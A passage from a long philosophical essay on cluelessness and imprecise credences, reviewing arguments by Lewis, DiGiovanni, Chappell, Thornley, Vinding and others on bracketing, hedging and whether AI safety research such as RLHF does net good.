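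Refraining is also a choice, and its total effects are just as obscure, but having to choose doesn't give someone grounds for an estimate. A student who has to tick a box in an exam may have no idea which answer is right. The choice doesn't reveal an estimate either. If the stakes are equal on both sides, someone who thinks a project is 51% likely to help will go ahead, and so will someone who is 99% sure. Someone who tosses a coin will go ahead half the time. The argument therefore shows that people will act as if they had some estimate, but not that any particular estimate is justified.

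### Slightly better than chance

Lewis has evidence that rough guesses are useful. In December 2017 he answered a question on a forecasting site about whether any EU country besides Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. He knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries and gave a probability of 10%. None of them scheduled one. The site uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on both outcomes, so he scored 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Across all his forecasts, on subjects from legislation to property prices, Lewis averaged about 0.23, while the median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions.

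Someone who put the probability of a referendum passing anywhere from 2% to 60% could not have said whether to bet against it at even odds, and so might have missed an easy profit. Lewis argues that guesses about the far future differ from such forecasts only in degree. Forecasters also rely on long chains of doubtful inferences and may be missing the most important consideration, yet they do better than chance. If their guesses about which actions are better for the world are even slightly more reliable than a coin flip, they should use them.

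DiGiovanni replies in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the forecasting record leaves open how precise our credences should be, especially in unfamiliar domains. Nobody has ever checked a guess about the total consequences of anything. The record is weak evidence that such guesses are useful, and the biases in which possibilities occur to people are evidence against it. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear which evidence is stronger, and that a hunch about this is only one more piece of evidence to weigh.

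Being right slightly more than half the time is also not enough if failures do more harm than successes do good. If they do twice as much, a person has to be right more than two thirds of the time to do good on average. Safety research might be like this, if most projects help a little and a few set off a race. Lewis's argument best supports guesses that resemble ordinary forecasts, such as whether a competitor will copy a product within a year. It gives much less support to a guess about the value of the next billion years.

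### A three-step money pump

People who find options incomparable also risk losing out for no reason. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) for this objection. Suppose a researcher can do a project whose expected value runs from −20 to +20 across her set of probability functions, or refrain, which is worth 0. She has decided to refrain, and a donor has promised a gift worth 1 unit if she does. A trader now makes her three offers:

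1. She may give up refraining and the gift, together worth 1, and do the project instead. Neither option is better on every function, so she is permitted to accept.
2. She may swap the project for refraining without the gift, worth 0. These are incomparable too, so she may accept again.
3. She may have the gift back for a fee of half a unit. This leaves her with 0.5 instead of 0 on every function, so she prefers to pay.

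She started with 1 and has ended with 0.5, and the trader can repeat the trades. A person who gave the project a single value could not lose this way. She would refuse the first offer if that value were below 1 and the second if it were above 0, and every number meets at least one of these conditions.

The pump works only under an assumption called decision-tree separability, that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead and not on those already turned down. Without it, the researcher can refuse the second offer because it would leave her with something worse than what she gave up earlier. DiGiovanni finds the assumption much less plausible than his own premise about what justifies a preference, and most people would think it sensible to take into account what one has given up. The assumption does have some appeal, because without it two people with the same beliefs, values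 and remaining options might be required to choose differently because of their pasts.

The real-life equivalent of a money pump is a researcher who keeps leaving a project and coming back to it, losing a few months each time. Those losses are a good reason to stick to a decision once she has made it, but they don't help her make it, because acting on any single estimate of the project's value, whether +15 or −15, would prevent them equally well.

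### Deferring to a better-informed self

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a more puzzling difficulty. Richard Yetter Chappell retells a version from Hare's later book in the comments on his own essay, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. Suppose you can't rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, even with $20 added to either. The two tickets are in separate closed bags, you have no idea which is in which, and the right-hand bag also contains $20. It seems obvious that you should take the right-hand bag, because it offers the same chance of each holiday plus $20.

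If you could see inside the bags, you would not prefer the right-hand one. If it held the Alps ticket, you would be choosing between the Alps with $20 and the beach, and you would have no preference. If it held the beach ticket, you would have no preference either. Incomparability therefore makes two attractive principles conflict. One is to take the better prospect, and the other is not to prefer what you know you wouldn't prefer with more information. The conflict disappears if you can put a single number on the value of each trip. If the Alps are worth $500 to you and the beach $400, then seeing inside would make you prefer the right-hand bag by $120 in one case and the left-hand bag by $80 in the other. On average, the right-hand bag is better by the extra $20 it contains.

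Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears (2025) derive a related conflict between two weak principles. One is that a gamble can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The other is that a gamble is better if it gives everyone a better prospect. Suppose a coin toss sends two friends either both to the Alps or both to the beach, with $20 each. Another toss sends one friend to each place, with no money. Both gambles give each friend an even chance of each holiday, so the first gives both friends a better prospect. But whichever outcomes of the two gambles we compare, one friend has the same holiday and $20 more in the first gamble, while the other has a different holiday that can't be ranked against the one in the second. So no outcome of the first gamble is clearly better than any outcome of the second.

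Chappell follows Hare in taking the better prospect, and so rejects DiGiovanni's premise that a preference must be endorsed by an idealised self. One commenter objected that Hare's better-informed self has extra facts, whereas DiGiovanni's idealised self has the same evidence as we do but reasons about it better. DiGiovanni adds that these principles don't tell us which of two actions has the better consequences. Like the money pump, they give us a reason to want a ranking without providing evidence for one.

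Evidence could come from other people. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, which replies to DiGiovanni, describes a researcher who has studied evidence you can't inspect and reports that option A has better expected consequences than option B. If you have good grounds to trust the researcher, the report is a reason to prefer A, just as a doctor's advice is a reason to choose a treatment. This seems right, but it doesn't tell you which option to prefer when the best-informed people disagree. Christiano and Habryka, for example, both knew the history of RLHF well but disagreed about whether the research had been worth doing.

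### When one action is plainly better

Chappell argues more directly that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be worse for the world than not starting one. If three premises imply that we can't, it is more likely that at least one of them is false than that the conclusion is true. Suppose someone thinks each premise is 80% likely to be true, independently of the others. Then all three are true with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%, and the conclusion must be at least that likely. This person can't consistently be 95% sure that the conclusion is false. To be that sure, they would have to give each premise a probability of at most about 37%, if the premises are independent and equally likely.

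DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can simply see that one action has better total consequences, as one might see that a wall is red. A belief about the total can be no better supported than the beliefs about all the consequences that make it up. A commenter on Chappell's essay illustrated the problem with an imaginary "Anti-Richard", who thinks nuclear war would be good on balance because the survivors might be more peaceful, or because aliens with better values might take our place. The commenter argued that evolution has removed the people who thought jumping off a cliff was safe, but has not trained anyone's judgment about the whole future. Chappell answered that every belief ultimately rests on contestable judgments, including the belief that the future will resemble the past.

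Chappell is more convincing about the universal claim than about hard cases. It is more reasonable to think that a nuclear war would be bad overall than to accept every premise of an argument that we can't say so. But it isn't similarly obvious whether RLHF research was good or bad. Chappell also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-term effects. This favours saving a life, but it hardly helps with RLHF, because the acceleration of AI development was also foreseeable, which makes the visible effects mixed.

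### Thornley's third option

Many of these arguments came up again during *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, held from 17 to 23 August 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The Forum published a selection of the 76 entries to the competition that Thornley won. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld an "outlier prize" of up to $50,000, which remains open. An essay by Magnus Vinding shared second place with an essay on bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about.

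The winning essay, Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), considers a claim X so obscure that its probability ranges from below 1% to above 99%. The table gives the expected number of lives each option would save at three of these probabilities.

| Option | X has probability 0.5% | 50% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 people if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
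| Save 100 people if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one person for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without the coin, neither bet is better than saving one person at every probability, so maximality permits saving just one. Thornley thinks that is plainly wrong, because at every probability at least one of the bets is far better. With the coin, even maximality rules out saving just one. The same goes for other actions that are not best on any function in the set, so DiGiovanni is wrong to conclude that total consequences never justify preferring one action to another.

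Thornley then proposes that it is wrong to choose an action that is not best on any function, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best on at least one. People can find such an action by asking what probabilities they would give if forced to name numbers, then maximising expected value on those. In practice this is almost the orthodox method. One commenter pointed out an important difference, that Thornley's rule lets a person use one function today and another tomorrow, and Thornley agreed that calling this "almost back to where we began" may have been an overstatement.

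Thornley conceded in the discussion that the essay's practical test does not rule actions out. Thornley had argued that donating $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is never the best option, because no amount of reflection could show that it was better than both donating $4.99 and donating $5.01. A commenter noted that $5 might be just as good as the other two amounts. Clifton also disliked the preference for tossing a coin to choose between the two bets, because once the coin has landed, the person holds one of the bets and again has no preference between it and saving one person for certain.

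Thornley's rule gives no new answer when the choice is between doing a piece of RLHF research and doing nothing. Each option is uniquely best on some function in the set, so both are permissible.

### Vinding's degrees

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that maximality gives all-or-nothing answers. Suppose a group of people face torture for the rest of their lives, and an action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality does not favour the action over doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence ruled out the added nanosecond, maximality would require the action.

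Vinding would measure how strongly the evidence favours an action. If its expected value compared with doing nothing runs from a negative number L to a positive number U, one simple measure is

degree = (U + L) / (U − L)

The result is close to 1 if nearly all of the range is positive, close to −1 if nearly all of it is negative, and 0 if it is evenly split between the two. A project with a range from −19 to +21 scores 2/40, or 0.05. Small certain benefits therefore still count, but less so as the uncertainty grows.

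The earlier example shows how much the degree depends on the endpoints. With 2.25 weeks of acceleration and a direct benefit of 0.055 percentage points, suppose the average harm from a lost week is between 0.01 and 0.03 points. The total effect then ranges from a benefit of 0.0325 points to a harm of 0.0125, and the degree is about +0.44. If the upper limit for a lost week is 0.04 instead, the greatest harm becomes 0.035 and the degree falls to about −0.04. Nobody knows which limit is right. DiGiovanni raises the general objection under Vinding's essay that if the endpoints are hopelessly vague, the degree is too.

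Clifton found a different problem in Vinding's formula for comparing two risky actions, which rates each action by the midpoint of its range of expected values. Suppose A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four probability functions, and B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's midpoint is 0 and B's is −1, so the formula favors A. Now add an unrelated event that will happen whichever action one chooses, with values of −1, −1, 1 and 1. A's totals become 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1. A's midpoint is now −1 and B's is 0, so the formula favors B, although the difference between the actions has not changed under any function. Vinding replied that a comparison of overall prospects might reasonably depend on the background, and that other graded measures may do better. The formula's dependence on the background is a serious weakness when it is applied to AI, because estimates of the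 background risk vary much more than estimates of any project's effect.

Even so, Vinding is right that we should not treat a range from −0.001 to +100 the same as one from −100 to +0.001. A commenter replied that the set contains no information about which of its functions are more plausible, so there is nothing to measure. But people who can judge which functions are plausible enough to include can probably also judge that some of those are more plausible than others.

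### Agents that learn by acting

*The Learning Trap* (2026), another entry, replaced intuitions with simulations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and the person who submitted it chose the line of argument and reproduced the results. In the main simulation, an agent faced ten projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. Over 500 steps it could try a project and receive a noisy signal of its value. Claude ran this 300 times with four kinds of agent:

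| Agent | How it chose | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Sampled from a single distribution and acted if the result beat 0 | about 661 |
| Imprecise, picks freely | Picked at random among options that no other option clearly beat | about 670 |
| Imprecise, defaults to safety | Acted only if a project's worst-case estimate was above 0 | exactly 0 |
| Random | Picked any project at random | near 0 |

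The cautious agent never acted because its ranges were too wide, and they stayed wide because it got no data without acting. The free picker started with the same beliefs but learned from its random choices, and by step 100 it had fewer than two options left to pick from on average. So incomparability itself did almost no harm here, but treating it as a reason for inaction forfeited everything the agent could have gained. DiGiovanni commented that he had never recommended inaction, only denied that impartial concern favours any option over any other.

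In another simulation, agents made a single choice and received no feedback. The code made their best guesses independent of the truth, so the guesses did no better than coin tosses over 200,000 trials. Claude advised critics of DiGiovanni to concede the point, but they should not do so on this evidence, because Lewis claims that real guesses are slightly correlated with the truth. With a correlation of 0.1, the guesser would have gained about 0.08 per decision, 40 times the standard error in the simulation.

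A third model supports exploring. A familiar activity yields 1 unit per step. An unfamiliar one either yields 2 per step or does 50 units of damage once, after which the agent returns to the familiar one. Exploring is worthwhile if the probability that the new activity is good exceeds 84% with 10 steps to go, 34% with 100 and 9% with 500. An agent whose probabilities for this range from 15% to 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, even under maximality. DiGiovanni objected that we don't know how many steps we have, and that discovering some new considerations doesn't mean discovering all those that determine the sign of the overall effect.

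A simulation with a known right answer can show how a decision rule behaves in a given kind of world, but not whether we live in that kind of world. The agents in the main simulation observed a signal of the thing they cared about, whereas OpenAI could observe whether customers liked its models but not whether the research had made a catastrophe more likely. The explorer in the third model also survives its mistakes, but people might not survive a mistake that raises the risk of human extinction.

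### A best guess about early RLHF research

A best-guess reasoner could start from the illustrative ranges used earlier for weeks of acceleration, harm per week and direct benefit. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three are independent, there is about a 62% chance that the research made catastrophe less likely, and the expected benefit is about 0.01 percentage points. These ranges are not specific to the early years, so the reasoner would then adjust them. A week lost in 2018 probably did less harm than a week lost now. But much of the follow-up research did not work until models were larger, so the early benefit was probably smaller too. Halving both the harm per week and the direct benefit keeps the expected benefit positive and the chance at 62%.

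A best-guess reasoner would be perhaps 60% confident that early RLHF research was slightly good for safety, and would say how fragile that estimate is. Whether the research helped or harmed safety still depends on a small difference in the harm from a lost week, so one good argument about overhang or early regulation might move the 60% to 45% or 70%. If there had been no time to think, 60% would still have been enough to go ahead by Lewis's standard, the balance of probabilities. But OpenAI's researchers had several years, and a best-guess reasoner would have spent some of that time working out how much harm a lost week does.

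## Choosing work when its overall effect cannot be signed

Someone who finds that 60% arbitrary still has to decide what to work on. *Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* describes this problem for a whole career. The work might prevent extinction or might help perpetuate suffering on an astronomical scale, and nobody has reliable estimates of either probability. If the total effect is indeterminate, maximality permits either doing the work or not doing it. Several proposals give more guidance without requiring a single probability.

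### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

Most people think a donor should prefer a malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, even if no one knows much about how either affects the far future. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) turns this intuition into a rule for setting aside, or "bracketing", the consequences one is clueless about. The rule treats those consequences as giving no reason to choose either option, without assuming that they are small or cancel out.

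The rule sorts consequences by beneficiary, which could be a person or a region of space and time. An effect is determinate if it has the same sign on every probability function in the set. There are two versions:

- Bottom-up bracketing takes beneficiaries one at a time, sets aside everyone for whom the effect is indeterminate, and adds up the effects on the rest. (If even that sum has no sign, the rule gives no verdict.)
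- Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups whose total effect is determinate, meaning groups that nobody else can join without making the total indeterminate. It favours an option that is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company could build a safeguard that stops scammers from using its chatbot against its users. The users would gain, but the safeguard would also block some customers' honest requests. The scammers also work in two cities, and the safeguard would lead them to concentrate on one. The city they leave would gain 10 units and the city they choose would lose 15. The probability that they choose the northern city could be anything from 20% to 80%, so the expected effect on each city ranges from −10 to +5 units. Nobody can say whether the safeguard would be good for future generations.

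| Who is affected | Effect on one function | Effect on another |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the chatbot | +3 | +3 |
| Customers with blocked requests | −1 | −1 |
| The northern city | +5 | −10 |
| The southern city | −10 | +5 |
| Future generations | −500 | +400 |
| Everyone together | −503 | +397 |

Bottom-up bracketing keeps only the users and the customers. Their total is +2, so it recommends building the safeguard. Top-down bracketing also counts the two cities, because together they lose 5 units on both functions. The largest group with a determinate total is therefore everyone except future generations. That total is −3, so top-down bracketing recommends against building the safeguard. If the scammers gave up, both versions would recommend building it.

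### Does bracketing favour the near term?

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes, because we usually know what is good for some people in the near future but hardly ever for people in the far future. Defenders of long-term causes reply that some events, such as extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence, would determine the course of the future, so we can tell whether they are good or bad. Kollin and colleagues answer that we would still be clueless about which actions make such events more likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

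This doesn't settle the matter for AI safety, because an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive today. On the least favourable function in the earlier example, and leaving unknown effects aside, the test for hidden goals lowers the risk of catastrophe by just under 0.003 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the test saves about 230,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many through the malaria charity, at $4,500 per life, would cost about $1 billion. The estimate is illustrative and probably too high for a single test, but even a thousandth of the effect would save about as many lives as a $1 million donation to the charity.

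So a bracketer can favour safety research over bednets without considering future generations, provided that the research lowers the risk to living people on every function. DiGiovanni doubts that we can know this about any project. If he is right, bracketing sets aside most living people too, and it can then recommend research for odd reasons. On the earlier range of 0.02 to 0.03 points per lost week, RLHF research changes the risk of catastrophe by between −0.01 and +0.0125 points. For a person with 40 years left to live, an increase of 0.0125 points amounts to losing about two days. Anyone who values a better chatbot at more than two days of life therefore gains on every function and still counts, while bottom-up bracketing sets aside people who hardly use one. Unless people who lose work to the chatbot lose more than keen users gain, the rule would recommend RLHF research because those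 users like the product, which is unlikely to be a safety researcher's reason for doing it.

### Totals or persons?

The safeguard example also shows the main objection to bottom-up bracketing. If we leave out future generations, the total effect is 3 − 1 + 10 − 15 = −3 whichever city the scammers choose. The researcher knows this in advance, yet bottom-up bracketing still recommends building the safeguard. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its total value is higher however the uncertain facts turn out.

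Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version, which never contradicts a determinate total. They also consider a compromise that follows the total when it has a sign and otherwise brackets from the bottom up. But the problem returns once we count future generations again, because the total then has no sign. The compromise therefore recommends the safeguard, even though the harm to the two cities still outweighs the gain to the users.

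Top-down bracketing also has an odd result. If we ignore the customers and assume that half the users live in each city, it recommends the safeguard for the northern users and residents alone, because the users gain and the effect on the other residents is indeterminate. The same is true in the south. But for both cities together, it recommends against the safeguard, because the total is 3 − 5 = −2. Kollin and colleagues accept this because the harm becomes determinate only when one considers the two cities together.

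*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), the pseudonymous essay that tied with Vinding's, defends the version of bracketing that Kollin and colleagues reject. It argues that if altruism is concern for individual people, the researcher should ask what each person could object to. The users could object if she left them exposed. A resident of either city who knew only what the researcher knows would have no reason to object to either choice. Top-down bracketing produces an objection that no resident has, by adding together the effects on the two cities.

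The essay supports this with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. There are infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive, and every one of them becomes 100 units better off. There is still exactly one person at each level, so if we ignore who is who, we see no improvement, even though everyone has gained. The case is good evidence that it matters who gains and who loses. It doesn't show that we should ignore people whose gains and losses are uncertain, and the essay doesn't claim that it does.

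One of the competition's judges, whose comments Aldred and Tremlett published, objected that the verdict depends on how we identify the people affected. If "the targets" are the residents of whichever city the scammers choose, the safeguard is certain to leave the targets 15 units worse off and the other city's residents 10 units better off. Under this description, the effect on everyone is determinate, and bottom-up bracketing now opposes the safeguard. A defender can reply that "the targets" is a description, not a person, and that no resident knows whether it applies to them. This reply seems fair when the people already exist and we can identify them in other ways.

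Bottom-up bracketing is less helpful with people who do not exist yet. Work that brings forward the release of a product like ChatGPT will affect who meets whom, and so who is born. In the comments on *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Clifton asked how the rule should treat a person who will live a happy life only if we take a particular action. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, everyone who would exist only if the work went ahead has a determinate interest in it, and everyone who would exist only if it didn't has the opposite interest. The rule can't set any of them aside, so the total becomes indeterminate again. Impartial Partially replied that a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, but that the prospect of a life of terrible suffering still counts against creating it.

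Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better as beneficiaries, because the same region exists whichever people live in it. As Impartial Partially notes, Clifton thinks this version is much more likely to give guidance, but also that regions of space don't seem to matter morally. A safety researcher who adopts bracketing therefore has to choose between this version and one that has a good rationale but may give no guidance.

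### Options that go round in a circle

Both versions can also rank three options in a circle. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, with names added, Ben's welfare depends on whether a treaty holds, and the probability that it holds could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Ann | Ben, if the treaty holds | Ben, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

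Between A and B, the effect on Ben is indeterminate, so the effect on Ann decides the comparison and A wins. B beats C for the same reason. But C is better for Ben than A by 8 or 10 units, depending on whether the treaty holds, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2. So C beats A, and the ranking is circular.

This could cost a bracketer money. Suppose she has A and knows that she will soon be offered a swap for B and, if she refuses, a swap for C. She can predict that if she refuses B, she will swap A for C. She prefers B to C, so she will take B. But she prefers A to B even after paying a small fee, so she pays the fee now to avoid the offers, although she could have kept A for free by refusing both.

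Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing ranks options by which one to choose, and need not be a claim about which is better. For a single choice, they suggest excluding an option only if another option beats it and everything it beats. This rule excludes nothing in the circle, so all three options are permissible, but it would exclude a slightly worse copy of A. For a series of choices, they first discard any plan if another available plan has a higher total on every probability function. This rules out paying the fee, because C has a higher total than A whether or not the treaty holds. That leaves B and C, and bracketing picks B.

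This prevents the loss, but the person ends up with B, even though bracketing alone ranks A above B after the fee. A researcher who uses bracketing should therefore list all her available projects before comparing them, because if she compares them two at a time as they come up, her choice may depend on the order.

### Setting aside a moral theory

In October 2025 DiGiovanni proposed applying the same idea to moral theories. Someone who is unsure which theory is right might average their verdicts, giving more weight to the theories they find more plausible. Suppose they give 90% of the weight to maximising total welfare and 10% to following their conscience. Kicking a puppy has an expected value anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000 on the first theory and scores −10 on the second. The weighted average runs from −901 to +899, so they can't say that kicking the puppy is wrong. DiGiovanni would set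 aside the theory that gives no verdict and follow the one that does.

He thinks this tends to favour near-term work for someone choosing a career. But suppose a friend on a safety team at an AI company urgently needs strategic advice. Giving it would take very little away from near-term causes, so DiGiovanni thinks one should probably give whatever advice the long-term views recommend. The proposal may therefore permit someone to turn down a career in AI safety and still require them to help with it when helping barely sets back near-term causes.

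Like beneficiaries, moral theories are hard to count. Honesty and loyalty might be two theories or two parts of one theory about good character, and how we count them can affect whether an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw should tell the press or only her manager. *Impartial Partially* adds that DiGiovanni's rule works from the top down, so a theory that gives no verdict alone can still affect the outcome as part of a larger group. This fits badly with his reason for setting such theories aside, which is that they give no grounds for objecting to either choice.

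### Combining projects that fail in opposite circumstances

*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) suggests judging projects in combination. Two projects that each do harm on some plausible view might together do good on every plausible view.

Let u, between 0 and 1, measure how harmful it is to accelerate AI. Suppose a piece of safety research is worth 4 − 6u, because its direct benefit is 4 but it also speeds up AI. Suppose also that work on slowing AI is worth −1 + 5u, because it has drawbacks of its own but does more good the more harmful acceleration is.

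| u | Safety research | Slowing development | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The research does harm if u is above two thirds, and the slowing work does harm if u is below one fifth. Together they are worth 3 − u, which is always positive. A person who splits her time between them does good for every value of u as long as she spends between 20% and about 67% of it on the research. At about 45%, the effects of u cancel out and the mixture is always worth about 1.27.

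Maximality then rules out doing nothing but still permits doing only the research, which is better than the mixture if u is low. St Jules thinks it is irrational to choose an option that is worse than another on some plausible view and better on none. He also favours combinations that are positive on every plausible view, but regards this as a personal preference.

The hedge works only because both projects depend on the same u. If the harm from the research depends on u and the benefit of slowing depends on a separate unknown v, the total is 3 − 6u + 5v, which can be anything from −3 to +8. Nicolas Macé, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, made a related objection in the comments on St Jules's essay. If every project could do its worst at once, and their effects can be added, a combination that is still positive must contain at least one project that is positive at its worst. One could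 then do that project alone. St Jules agreed that this was true of his own illustration, but replied that hedging can still help when one project does well exactly where another does badly.

Hedging covers only dangers that people have identified, because nobody can choose a second project to offset a harm they haven't thought of. If the two projects together also have unknown effects worth between −4 and +4 units, the total runs from −2 to +7, so it could be positive or negative.

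A researcher also cannot count other people's work as her hedge. If campaigners would try to slow AI anyway, her decision still adds 4 − 6u to the total. To hedge, she has to do some of the work on slowing AI herself or pay for work that would not otherwise happen, for example by donating part of her salary.

### Waiting, learning and building capacity

Lewis would investigate the considerations that matter most, even if they are harder to study than the immediate effects. With imprecise credences, the case for study can be even stronger. The earlier project, worth between −20 and +20, does either 100 units of good, with probability p, or 100 units of harm, and p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A study that uses resources worth 5 units and reveals which it will be is worth 100p − 5, or between 35 and 55, because the researcher goes ahead only if the project is good. For every value of p in that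 range, the study is better than going ahead now or never doing the project, so maximality requires it.

No study will reveal the total effect of a piece of safety research. A realistic study might move the range for p to 0.45–0.65 or to 0.35–0.55. In both cases the sign remains indeterminate, and the researcher has given up 5 units only to face another choice between incomparable options. Learning is most useful for questions whose answers would move the whole range to one side of the point where the sign changes, such as whether a technique has any commercial use.

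DiGiovanni also objects that waiting has side effects. Someone who saves money may encourage others to save what they would otherwise have spent on something urgent. A person who spends months on one question may then give it too much weight and pick a worse project than they would have at the start. These effects seem minor, and a study that is certain to reveal the answer would remain worthwhile unless they did 35 units of harm. But if the study has only a 20% chance of revealing the answer, and the researcher would not do the project without it, the study's advantage over never doing the project may be as small as 0.2 × 40 − 5 = 3 units, which minor side effects could easily outweigh.

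Building capacity means putting one's future self, or other people with similar values, in a better position to act. Training safety researchers and gaining influence over AI companies are ambitious ways to do this, but they can backfire, as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have done. Saving money and sharing research selectively are less risky. But whoever acts later can't undo an irreversible mistake, and money saved for AI safety is useless if the decisive events happen before anyone spends it.

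Kollin and colleagues admit that their bracketing rule for a series of choices may fail to recommend gathering information that would change which beneficiaries count. A researcher who sets future generations aside because she is clueless about how her work affects them may then have no reason to find out what would help them.

### Reasons that do not depend on the total

DiGiovanni advises people who can't tell which action has the best total consequences to rely on other things they value, such as integrity and care for the people they love. He thinks separating these reasons from the total is less arbitrary than separating some consequences from others. Not all of these reasons favour safety research.

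Honesty matters more to how people do safety research than to whether they do it. A researcher who can't tell whether a project helps overall should not assure a funder that it makes the world safer. Honesty is also a reason to do work that exposes a weak safeguard or a misleading benchmark, and to avoid work that mainly serves to advertise a product as safe.

Special responsibilities fall mainly on developers. A company that releases a chatbot ought to find out whether the chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, just as a firm that builds a bridge ought to inspect it. The company has this duty even if a safer chatbot sells better and intensifies competition. An outsider has no such duty to fix the company's product, and may have responsibilities to children, patients or students that count against moving to an AI laboratory.

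The duty not to impose risks on others is the most serious of these reasons against some safety work. On the less favourable of the two estimates used above, RLHF research raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.0125 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that is a million expected deaths among people who never agreed to the risk. On the more favourable estimate, the research saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one has a reason to refrain, even though the overall effect cannot be signed. St Jules points out that on some moral theories no amount of good done elsewhere makes up for breaking a rule, so hedging may not remove this objection.

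A duty not to impose any risk without consent would also forbid driving, and probably handing out bednets, so it needs a threshold, which nobody has set for research. It is also debatable whether a researcher imposes a risk when other people turn the work into a product. The duty counts most strongly against training more capable models, less against techniques that make them more profitable, and hardly at all against testing them for hidden goals.

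Concern for people alive now favours work on scams, dangerous advice and other present harms, as well as work that clearly makes a catastrophe in the next few decades less likely. It could count against safety work that delays powerful AI, because some people will die of diseases that such AI might have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, each week of delay would mean about 115,000 more deaths. If an extra week to prepare lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.02 percentage points, it saves 1.6 million lives in expectation. On these figures the delay is still worth it for people alive today, but it would not be if the week lowered the risk by less than about 0.0014 percentage points. Even someone who cares only about people alive now therefore needs a rough estimate of how much a week of delay lowers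 the risk.
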